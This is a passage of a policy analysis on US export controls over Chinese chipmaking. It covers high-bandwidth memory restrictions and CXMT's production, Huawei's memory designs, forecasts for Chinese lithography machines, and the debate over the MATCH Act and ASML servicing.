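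The rule depends more on the foundry than on the packager. Designers accept the inspection because they want dies from TSMC or another foundry within American jurisdiction. If a Chinese foundry could make comparable dies in volume, chips made there would bypass the approved packagers. The development to watch for is therefore the entry of such a foundry into logic manufacturing, which depends on lithography.

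Ordinary progress in chips could also weaken the rule. Apple's M4 processor for laptops and tablets, from 2024, already has 28 billion transistors. As chips like it pass the limit, the Bureau will have to rely on its list of trusted designers, raise the limit faster than planned, or put many harmless products through extra checks. The scheduled increases suggest that the limit will need revising about every two years.

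### How makers build an HBM stack

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the standard working memory in computers and phones. An HBM stack consists of several DRAM dies piled on a base die that routes data in and out. Thousands of vertical wires called through-silicon vias run through the layers. The first stacks had four DRAM dies, and the tallest now have sixteen.

The amount of data that a stack can deliver follows from the number of connections and their speed:

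Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) = connections × speed of each (gigabits per second) ÷ 8

HBM3E has 1,024 data connections. At 9.2 gigabits per second each, they carry about 1,180 gigabytes per second. HBM4, the next generation, has 2,048.

*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) divides the difficulty of making HBM into the DRAM dies, the base die and the bonding that holds them together. Each DRAM cell stores its charge in a capacitor built in a hole 40 to 60 times as deep as it is wide. Smaller cells allow faster and more efficient memory but require more precise etching and lithography. The base die limits the speed of the whole stack. Memory makers used to produce it with their own processes, but from about HBM4 onward the best versions need an advanced logic process, so the leading firms have turned to TSMC.

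Bonding matters because HBM failures are the most common cause of AI chip failures. It is difficult because the dies are thin enough to warp and the heat from so many layers has to escape. SK Hynix heats all the layers together and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. It developed the compound over years with Namics, a Japanese supplier that sells it only to SK Hynix. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is reportedly adopting the same method. No export control prevents CXMT from buying an equivalent compound, but it has to find a supplier and adapt the material to its own process, which will probably take years.

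### The December 2024 control

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security made HBM itself subject to licensing for China. Until then, Chinese firms could buy stacks from Samsung and attach them to their own processors. The control covers stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, where

Density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack

An HBM3E stack that delivers 1,200 gigabytes per second and measures about 11 by 11 millimetres has a bandwidth density of 9.9 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, almost five times the limit. To meet the limit at the same size, it would have to slow to 242 gigabytes per second. When the Bureau issued the rule, it said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. A version of the foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

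This threshold stays useful longer than the transistor count in the foundry rule. Each new generation of HBM delivers more data from about the same area, so it exceeds the threshold by more than the last one did. Few ordinary products come close to the threshold.

The control has a large exception for memory already inside a finished AI chip, which falls under the rules for chips instead. Each H200 that the United States licenses for China contains six HBM3E stacks, so the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong contain 3.6 million. These stacks do not help Huawei make its own processors, but the H200s would meet some of the need among Chinese AI developers that the HBM control is supposed to leave unmet.

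### The stockpile postponed the effect

The US government signalled for nine months that it would restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). During that time, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung, according to AI Frontiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security then left a month between announcing the rule and enforcing it, and Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million stacks during that month.

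AI Frontiers calculates that the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors. That is 13 million stacks divided by eight per processor, which is right only if no stack ends up in a faulty chip. With the 70 percent yield that AI Frontiers uses elsewhere for finished chips, the number falls to about 1.1 million. Either way, Chinese chipmakers had a supply that could last a year or two.

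China's supply of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to have been running down by late 2026. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes existing foreign supplies as diminishing. Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026) reports that Huawei has asked prospective customers for its planned Ascend 960DT processor to supply their own HBM. Four Chinese chip designers, including Huawei, raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory became more expensive. Some controlled memory still reaches China through unofficial channels.

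So a control that began at the end of 2024 probably did not have a strong effect until 2026, when CXMT began sending out samples of a domestic replacement. If the Bureau had acted without notice, the control might have had its full effect for a year or more before a Chinese product was close to ready.

### What the equipment controls slow down

The December 2024 package also restricted tools for making HBM, to keep China from replacing the memory it could no longer buy. The results so far are mixed. CXMT's total DRAM capacity roughly tripled, from about 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to about 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). Its target for 2026 was only about 300,000. The sudden flattening is consistent with a shortage of tools, but CXMT may instead have filled its buildings.

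AI Frontiers cites an analysis concluding that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, expanding production and moving to newer generations should both become harder. Gaps in the controls have helped CXMT. Companies based in Japan and the Netherlands are exempt from the American rule because their governments run their own controls. The Bureau also left CXMT off the Entity List, the American list of foreign companies that suppliers may not serve without a licence. AI Frontiers attributes this omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that earns 45 percent of its revenue in China.

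Chinese toolmakers also threaten these controls, though more at some steps than at others. Zakaria found that two Chinese firms, AMEC and Naura, already advertise machines that can etch through-silicon vias, despite the American restriction on such machines. He concludes that etching and deposition, the step that adds thin films of material, will not hold CXMT back. His own figures leave some room for doubt, because China met only about 15 percent of its need for advanced etching tools and 5 to 10 percent of its need for deposition tools. Most of the machines still came from abroad, so even if the Chinese tools work, there may not be enough of them yet.

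Zakaria expects lithography to be the real obstacle. CXMT can probably use older lithography machines to make DRAM good enough for HBM4, but not for its successor, HBM4E. CXMT's HBM4 would also be slower than the best HBM4, because China lacks an advanced logic process for the base die.

### Has China started volume production?

Reports from the second half of 2026 disagree on whether CXMT is producing HBM3E yet:

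| Source | Date | Account |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | August | CXMT has begun production in small quantities |
| Reuters | 28 October | Samples are with customers; limited production should start within two months |
| Tom's Hardware | 25 November | No Chinese maker has HBM in volume |
| EconoTimes | 7 December | CXMT is making limited amounts |

The reports disagree partly because they use different words for the stages of production. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* probably refers to what Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls risk production, a trial run before the manufacturer has proved the process. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) describes the next step, producing limited amounts for sale. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production*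 (2026) may mean that this step has begun, but it gives no start date or quantity. None of these accounts contradicts Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, on the main point that China had no volume production of HBM as of late November.

CXMT's earlier plans also slipped. It had aimed to launch HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, in the first half of 2026, but Wccftech reported in the spring that CXMT had not placed orders for mass production. Later reports put the target at the end of the year.

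CXMT sent the HBM3E samples to Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and to Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Reuters' sources put the yield, the share of output that meets specifications, at 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them said the product performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. A year earlier, Zakaria had concluded that CXMT's existing DRAM process could support HBM only up to HBM3. The product CXMT calls HBM3E seems to be roughly what he predicted.

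Other Chinese companies are further behind. YMTC, which makes the flash memory used for storage, reportedly plans to devote about half of a new plant to DRAM and is working on HBM. XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, and the packager JCET are also joining the effort, according to Digital Today.

### What a yield of 25 percent means for finished chips

A chipmaker with low yield can still produce memory, but it wastes more wafers. At a 25 percent yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers for each good stack as it would at SK Hynix's 70 percent.

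CXMT has reportedly planned to move 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM. To estimate how many finished processors those wafers could supply, suppose also that each wafer holds 500 dies, each HBM stack uses eight dies, each processor needs eight stacks (as the Ascend 910C does), and 70 percent of packaged processors work. The calculation leaves out the wafers for base dies.

| HBM yield | Good stacks a year | Working processors a year |
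|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 million | 0.8 million |
| 25% | 11 million | 1.0 million |
| 30% | 14 million | 1.2 million |
| 70% | 32 million | 2.8 million |

A million processors a year would be a large number. In February, AI Frontiers estimated that all Chinese makers together might produce enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to an H100, but called the estimate highly uncertain. (It puts the memory at 7 million dies, but the figures are only consistent if it means complete stacks.) Even 600,000 now looks too high, because volume production had not started by late November.

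The table shows what CXMT could make if it carried out its whole plan, which it drew up for HBM3. Limited production of HBM3E will be much smaller. With a tenth of the planned wafers and a yield of 25 percent, CXMT could make enough memory for about 100,000 processors a year. So for the next year or so, the number of wafers CXMT commits will matter more than a few percentage points of yield.

Whether CXMT can improve its yield quickly depends on where in production the losses occur. Losses in stacking compound, because a stack of n layers succeeds with probability pⁿ if each layer succeeds with probability p. CXMT's yield of 25 percent over eight layers would mean that 84 percent of layers succeed, while SK Hynix's 70 percent would mean about 96 percent. At twelve layers, the same success rates per layer would give yields of about 12 percent for CXMT and 59 percent for SK Hynix. If stacking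 explains CXMT's low yield, taller stacks would be out of its reach until it improved its bonding considerably.

But the losses may come earlier, when the dies are made. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), from a small Hungarian hardware site, seems to give a yield of 30 percent for making the dies and 70 percent for assembling them, or 21 percent overall. If so, CXMT stacks dies fairly well and its main trouble is the DRAM itself. This evidence is thin, and it conflicts with the view in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* that assembly could limit supply even once the dies are good enough. It would fit reports that CXMT is struggling with a new transistor design for its DRAM. Zakaria regards that as a problem to be solved through practice, which no export control prevents.

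Chinese chipmakers will accept the higher cost of CXMT's HBM for now, because they have little choice of supplier and the government backs them. HBM makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip, so if CXMT's stacks cost 2.8 times as much as SK Hynix's, the whole chip would cost about 1.9 times as much. A private company with a choice of suppliers would buy elsewhere at that price.

### Huawei's memory, and processors that need less of it

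Huawei may be a second source. It announced its own HBM in September 2025, and Downing reports that it now ships HBM without naming who makes it. AI Frontiers suggested that CXMT might make it, or that Huawei might make it with partners. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) reports claims that Huawei is building DRAM factories through a joint venture with SwaySure, a state-controlled memory company. Huawei denies this. Until someone identifies the manufacturer, outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei's memory adds to China's supply or is part of CXMT's output. The request that customers bring their own HBM suggests that Huawei does not have enough.

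Huawei's next design would use more data connections instead of faster ones. At a conference in February 2027, Huawei researchers are to describe a stack with 4,096 connections, twice as many as HBM4. By the bandwidth formula, it could match an HBM4 stack running at 10 gigabits per second per connection while running at only 5. The lower speed could suit a company without access to the best base dies. But the stack is harder to assemble. According to Peddie, it has five layers joined by wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding, which fuses whole wafers directly, without solder, so the maker cannot remove bad dies first. If 80 percent of the dies on each wafer are good, only about a third of the stacks will have five good layers. TechNode notes that the original report did not establish how close the design is to commercial production.

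Huawei also tries to use less HBM. Its Ascend 950, announced in 2025, comes in one version for reading a user's prompt, with memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, and another for writing the answer and for training, with memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second. Reading needs less memory bandwidth because a model can process all the words of a prompt together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it fetches. When the model writes, it produces one word at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again for each. Splitting the work saves the faster memory for writing. Zakaria lists more radical substitutes, such as stacked flash memory and chips that compute inside the memory, and judges all of them far from adoption.

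### How the memory shortage affects the control

The HBM control refuses supply to one country, so it does not need the global shortage. The shortage still affects it in several ways.

While memory is scarce, South Korean makers lose little revenue by obeying the ban on sales to China. The same is true of companies that sell AI chips. When memory is plentiful again, the South Korean makers will have a reason to ask their own government and the US government for access to the Chinese market.

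The shortage also adds a cost to CXMT's HBM that its accounts may not show. According to CNAS, HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. If that ratio assumes normal yields, CXMT would need about eight to eleven times as many at its 25 percent yield. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, so each wafer that CXMT moves to HBM costs it very profitable sales of ordinary memory. A company that cared only about profit would therefore limit how many wafers it moved to HBM.

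In the longer run, the high prices caused by the shortage help new entrants by funding factories that could one day end the exclusive supply. CXMT's revenue more than doubled in 2025, to about $8 billion, and EconoTimes reports 269 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026. High prices have also drawn YMTC into DRAM.

### When the HBM control might lose its force

The main threat to the HBM control is that Chinese makers will produce HBM themselves. The risk that they produce enough to undermine the control probably begins in 2027 or 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT could mass-produce HBM3E in 2027. If it then used 60,000 wafers a month and raised its yield to 50 percent, it could supply memory for about 2 million processors a year. Both conditions would be hard to meet, and yields have fallen short before. Some experts Zakaria cites expected CXMT's yield on HBM3, which is easier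 to make, to pass 40 percent no earlier than the second half of 2026.

The control on quality should last longer. Samsung was shipping samples of HBM4E to major customers in July 2026, while CXMT was trying to make HBM3E that performs like HBM3. If Zakaria is right about lithography, the gap will widen again when China reaches HBM4, perhaps around the end of the decade. But a Chinese processor with older memory can run a dangerous model, though more slowly and at greater cost.

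How long equipment controls last depends on the tool. Chinese etching tools could replace most imports within a few years if Naura and AMEC keep growing. Hybrid bonding tools were still uncontrolled when AI Frontiers wrote in February 2026. It expects future generations of HBM to need them, and Huawei's new design already does. AI Frontiers recommends restricting these tools with as little warning as possible, even if that means less agreement with allies. Acting without allies could badly weaken the restriction, since a ban that Japanese or Dutch toolmakers did not follow would only move the orders to them.

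## How long can lithography controls hold?

CXMT's memory and Huawei's processors both depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands. The controls on those machines can be effective without a shortage, but they will stop working once a Chinese toolmaker can supply machines that chipmakers use in volume. Forecasts for when that will happen range from 2030 to the 2040s. Chinese factories already own more than 300 of the older immersion machines, and Congress is considering a bill that would stop ASML from servicing them.

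### What the two kinds of machine do

The finest repeating lines that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depend on its light and its optics:

Smallest half-pitch = k × λ ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

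Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A layer of ultra-pure water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, compared with a maximum of 1 in air, which gives a resolution limit of about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and a numerical aperture of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nanometres. They are much harder to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. They make the light by firing a laser at droplets of tin.

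Chipmakers can print features smaller than the DUV limit by multipatterning, which means splitting one dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them in turn. TSMC used this method on immersion machines to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. The number is a label for the chip generation and doesn't match any measurement on the chip.

Exposing a layer several times slows production and lowers yield. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, so a layer that needs three exposures cuts the rate to 110. Each exposure also has to line up with the previous ones, and ASML's machines keep the alignment error to about 2.5 nanometres. If a chip needed 20 extra exposures and each ruined one percent of the dies, those exposures alone would ruin about 18 percent of the dies.

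### Why the machines are hard to copy

ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components (Low, Turner and Dean, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, 2026). Some suppliers, including Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, led their fields before EUV existed. ASML has also tied the most important suppliers to itself. It bought Cymer, which makes light sources, and owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. Its contracts forbid core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

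A rival that obtained every component would still need a chipmaker willing to run an unfinished machine on real wafers. ASML spent well over a decade developing EUV machines before they were commercial, which it could afford because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company. TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that the TSMC director in charge of EUV called them "one team". Nikon and Canon also tried to develop EUV but never brought a machine to market.

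Chinese toolmakers have lacked that kind of customer. SMEE, a state-backed firm founded in Shanghai in 2002, built a prototype 90-nanometre DUV machine in 2011 but has sold almost none. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Chipmakers avoided it because ASML's machines gave them better yields and more wafers an hour.

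### The controls so far

In 2018 the first Trump administration began working with the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, and the following year the Netherlands held back a sale. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

Controls on immersion DUV took much longer. The American controls of October 2022 covered many kinds of chipmaking equipment, but American firms are strongest in steps other than lithography, such as etching and deposition. A few months later, SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* argued that the biggest gaps were still open. In 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their rules, and the Dutch began to require licences for the more advanced immersion machines. The Dutch rule came with a delay of about four months, and ChinaTalk's *Lithography* predicted that Chinese firms would use that time to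 stockpile spare parts.

China also had time to stockpile machines. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to a count that Low and colleagues cite. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines bought before the restrictions took effect.

The controls have two gaps. Some Chinese factories can still buy the NXT:1980Di, a 2015 ASML immersion model that can make 7-nanometre chips with multipatterning. ASML and Tokyo Electron can also still maintain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which American toolmakers are not allowed to do, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The Commerce Department has not substantively updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024.

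### A forecast from ASML's own history

In June 2026, Low and colleagues published a forecast for the AI Futures Project and The Substrate of when Chinese lithography machines will enter large-scale commercial use. They chose that milestone because a prototype can come more than a decade earlier. To count, DUV machines must be good enough to make 7-nanometre chips, and EUV machines good enough to make 5-nanometre chips.

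The method takes the time that the industry leaders needed to get from one milestone to another and adds it to the year when China reached the earlier milestone. Low and colleagues do this with several pairs of milestones, some for the industry as a whole and some for particular machines:

| Goal | What the leaders did | Years | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV | Nikon's first DUV machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding (2002) | 2032 |
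| DUV | ASML's first commercial DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first comparable machine (2011) | 2038 |
| DUV | ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2033 |
| DUV | ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's prototype (2025) | 2036 |
| EUV | Research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Made in China 2025 plan (2015) | 2038 |
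| EUV | Research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Huawei and others step up work (2021) | 2044 |
| EUV | ASML's demonstration machines (2008) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2037 |
| EUV | ASML's demonstration machines (2006) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype (2025) | 2039 |

Huawei has links to the toolmaker Yuliangsheng and is heavily involved in the government project that produced the Shenzhen prototype. The forecast dates for a DUV machine cluster around 2035, and those for an EUV machine run from the late 2030s into the 2040s. Low and colleagues offer these dates as starting points, and say that anyone forecasting either machine for the 2020s needs a strong justification.

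China might develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did, for several reasons. ASML tried xenon before it settled on tin for its light source, and China can skip that step and others like it. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and members of the Shenzhen project told Reuters that their prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. The project also buys second-hand ASML components, and about 100 recent graduates are working on reverse-engineering parts. A state investment fund has $48 billion to spend in its current phase and explicitly targets lithography. AI could help with software and simulation, though much of the work will still have to wait for physical experiments. How much AI will speed up the work is especially hard to judge from ASML's history, because ASML had no comparable help.

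Other differences could make China slower. Its suppliers have less experience, and its chipmakers are weaker partners than ASML had. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC, China's leading foundry, took in $8 billion in 2024. Existing controls on etching, deposition and measuring tools make it harder to test a new lithography machine on advanced chips. China also makes less than one percent of the light-sensitive chemicals it needs for DUV, so a finished Chinese machine might still depend on chemicals from Japan.

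### How much weight the forecast can bear

The ranges look more precise than they are. The two EUV estimates based on the Shenzhen prototype differ by only two years because both use ASML's history, with different starting dates. A single precedent is not enough to estimate how much the time varies from one toolmaker to another. ASML also succeeded at EUV, while Nikon and Canon, both experienced toolmakers, failed, so using ASML's timeline to estimate a date for China assumes that China will succeed.

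SMEE's record makes the earliest DUV date, 2032, look too optimistic. In 2026, 24 years after its founding and six years before that date, the company still struggled to deliver 90-nanometre machines for the demanding layers of a chip. Low and colleagues acknowledge that SMEE started with much less than ASML did.

On the other hand, a follower may be able to move faster than ASML did. ASML's customers moved between chip generations over many years and had no use for a 7-nanometre machine in 2007. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on ASML's machines, so it would have to adapt its process to a Chinese machine but not reinvent multipatterning. This applies much more to DUV than to EUV, which no Chinese chipmaker has used in production.

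Earlier forecasts differ from this one less than their dates suggest. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. ASML's own EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 even if volume production were still a decade away. His DUV forecast conflicts more seriously with this one, unless he meant machines for older chips. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If China takes that long to catch up, it will do so between 2034 and 2039.

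Chinese industry leaders have been fairly cautious. A group that included executives of the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC proposed that the five-year plan ending in 2030 aim for stable production at 14 nanometres and a 7-nanometre trial line with only domestic equipment. If China met those goals, large-scale 7-nanometre production could follow in the early 2030s, near the early end of the forecast.

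### Chinese machines in late 2026

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started making DUV machines. ASML's market value fell by about $44 billion on the news. However, "mass production" overstates the planned scale. According to Tom's Hardware, the company planned about five immersion machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, while ASML delivers around 130 in a typical year.

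Reuters identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed engineers from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The first machines were to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing on production lines. The machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning. Nobody outside the project has seen figures for its speed or accuracy. Many critical components come from Japan, and delays there have held back production. At the end of October, Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, still judged the new machines not ready for production.

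This fits the DUV forecast reasonably well. The report of five test machines came a year after Yuliangsheng's prototype, and the forecast puts volume production at 7 nanometres another seven to ten years away. Building machines in large numbers will also take time. If Aishengna built 20 machines in 2027 and doubled its output every year, its total would not pass the number of immersion machines already in China until 2031. Even then, the country would only have doubled its fleet, and only if the Chinese machines worked as well as ASML's.

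EUV is much further away. The Shenzhen prototype has produced light since early 2025 but had not exposed a wafer as of August 2026. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached a light output of about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production machines. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that it said was 90 percent domestic. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the source three to five years from mass production.

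Power matters because a wafer needs a certain dose of light. With the same optics, a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long as a 600-watt source to deliver that dose. The three-to-five-year estimate covers only the light source, which is one part of the machine, so it doesn't predict when EUV chips will be produced.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is meant to close the two gaps. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate on 2 April 2026. It would ban sales of every immersion DUV machine, whereas Dutch rules cover only some models (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). It would also restrict other equipment, including machines that etch at very low temperatures. Factories in China that American or allied firms control could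 keep buying.

As introduced, the bill would tighten restrictions on five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. It sets a presumption of denial for them that covers servicing, spare parts and technical support as well as new machines, and it would automatically cover their subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware notes that officials currently have to assess each subsidiary separately, so a company can gain time by setting up a new one.

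Allied governments would have 150 days to match these rules. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines, although a national security waiver could extend the talks. The bill's supporters also raise fairness. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), who is the lead Senate sponsor, complains that allied firms fill the orders American toolmakers have to refuse.

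A statute would also bind the president. Recent administrations have set these controls by regulation, which a later administration can withdraw. ChinaTalk stresses that no future president acting alone could undo the act's core restrictions, though a reluctant administration could still interpret them narrowly or enforce them weakly.

### Do controls on machines outlast controls on chips?

CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) makes the main case for the bill. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a smuggled chip helps China only for a while. Refusing to sell China a lithography machine limits its production well into the future, because the machine can make chips for many years.

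The argument is sound for machines that China has not yet bought, but the ones it already uses last a long time. Chiu counts 343 DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chipmaking. A ban on new sales would stop that fleet from growing but would not reduce its current output, so the bill's near-term effect depends mostly on the servicing clause.

CNAS says that ASML's service prolongs the life of machines that might otherwise become unusable. Estimates of how soon they would fail without it vary widely. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the affected tools would stop within a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, expects Huawei's fleet to become obsolete within a few years. In 2023, ChinaTalk wrote that immersion machines can run for months without maintenance and for much longer without a spare part.

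A simple calculation shows how much depends on the failure rate. It starts with 343 machines and assumes that the same percentage of the remaining ones fails each year, with no replacements:

| Machines that fail each year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 309 | 250 | 203 |
| 20% | 274 | 176 | 112 |
| 30% | 240 | 118 | 58 |

If 20 percent of the fleet failed in the first year, China would lose 69 machines, more than three times the 20 that Aishengna plans to build in 2027. Those 20 would make up for the losses only if fewer than 6 percent of the fleet failed.

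Nobody knows the real rate, because it depends on who would do the work and where the parts would come from. Finding people to do the work is probably easier than getting the parts. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff in Chinese factories full time, and ChinaTalk reports that most of these engineers are Chinese and hired locally. They could take jobs with the factories or with Chinese contractors. For some specialised repairs, ASML sends people from abroad, who would be harder to replace.

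Parts are a bigger problem. The lasers that produce DUV light wear out, and replacements come mainly from Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to tell whether these suppliers could still deliver to a factory that ASML is not allowed to enter. The Chinese firm RSLaser might supply a substitute. Chinese factories have also prepared by hiring third-party engineers and buying parts on the grey market, and they could strip some machines for parts to keep others running. They would most likely lose machines gradually and get worse yields from those that remain. That would hurt China, especially because CXMT needs its immersion machines to make better memory, but it would not shut the factories within a year.

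### Would ending service hand China the fleet?

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein 2026), published on the website LithoWar, makes the sharpest criticism of the bill. Its pseudonymous author reports 30 years of work in semiconductor lithography. The essay argues that if ASML has to abandon its machines, a Chinese toolmaker such as Aishengna can service them, take them apart and copy them. It values the fleet at more than $25 billion. Worse, in the author's view, China would gain access to the data the machines generate as they run. Even the factories that use the machines cannot see this data now, and ASML relies on it to improve its designs.

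The weaker part of this argument is about taking machines apart. China already owns the machines and can open one whenever it is willing to lose that machine's output. Five machines would be about 1.5 percent of the fleet. Low and colleagues list taking apart DUV machines as one of the ways China can already learn, and Chinese engineers are reverse-engineering ASML components for the EUV project. So far that has not given them a competitive machine. Ending service would remove the commercial reason to leave the rest of the fleet intact, but engineers would learn much less from the hundredth machine than from the first few.

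The argument about data is more plausible because it fits ASML's own history, in which toolmakers learned most from machines running real wafers. A Chinese firm maintaining several hundred machines would get the practice that SMEE never had, because chipmakers would have no other firm to turn to. How much it learned would depend on whether it could extract and interpret the data without ASML's software. The essay also says there are no shortcuts in lithography, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that access to the fleet would be an irreversible disaster.

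Supporters of the bill say China already learns from the current servicing arrangement. Chiu argues that continued American and allied servicing speeds up China's development of its own machines, and CNAS argues that Chinese engineers build expertise by working with foreign equipment. Both sides may be right about different kinds of knowledge. Engineers employed by ASML learn to operate and repair its machines, and they would keep that knowledge if service ended. Ending service would stop new training from ASML, but it would also leave the engineers already trained to maintain the machines on their own.

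### Do limited sales keep China dependent?

@lithos_graphein goes further and defends some sales of new machines. The essay argues that as long as Chinese factories can buy from ASML, they will not risk buying a domestic machine, so no domestic toolmaker gets the production experience it needs. Its best evidence is that Nikon, by the essay's account, builds immersion machines as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced factories. ASML holds 98.7 percent of the market and Nikon the rest. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has likewise warned that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, though ASML has a stake in the matter.

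SMEE's failure to sell its DUV machine fits this account. The case for dependence is also stronger for lithography machines than it was for the H200, because ASML's customers continue to need its engineers and parts, whereas Nvidia loses most of its control over a chip once it is delivered.

Limited sales of foreign machines may not block Chinese toolmakers forever, because Chinese factories are increasingly not free to choose their machines. Since the end of 2025, they have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. Aishengna will therefore have customers even if its machines are worse. The most advanced factories have also lost access to ASML's newer immersion machines, so SMIC already has a reason to help a domestic supplier. Limited sales can probably still slow the shift to Chinese machines by reducing how often factories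 need them, but they also let China make more of the chips that the controls are meant to limit in the meantime.

Much of the dispute is about timing. Someone who thinks the next three or four years will decide the competition in AI will want to reduce the output of the lithography machines China already has, and ending service is the only lithography measure that could do so. LithoWar dismisses that urgency and expects China's current chips to become obsolete anyway. If the 2030s matter more, keeping Chinese toolmakers out of the factories becomes more important. The threat to end service may then be more useful than carrying it out, because Washington can do so only once and would lose whatever ASML's staff could tell it about how the machines are used.

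### The Dutch objection

The Netherlands objects above all to the bill's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that extend beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch cabinet maintains that it should decide what Dutch companies may export. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

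China's share of ASML's system sales had already fallen from 41 percent in 2024 to about 20 percent in 2026, so money is only part of the disagreement. CNAS concedes that the United States is asking allied firms to give up revenue from China while American firms may sell some AI chips there. It recommends tightening American chip controls too, but considers the bill justified despite the diplomatic friction. ChinaTalk expects the alliance to survive, but notes that in 1982 European governments told their companies to defy American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline, and the United States backed down within months.

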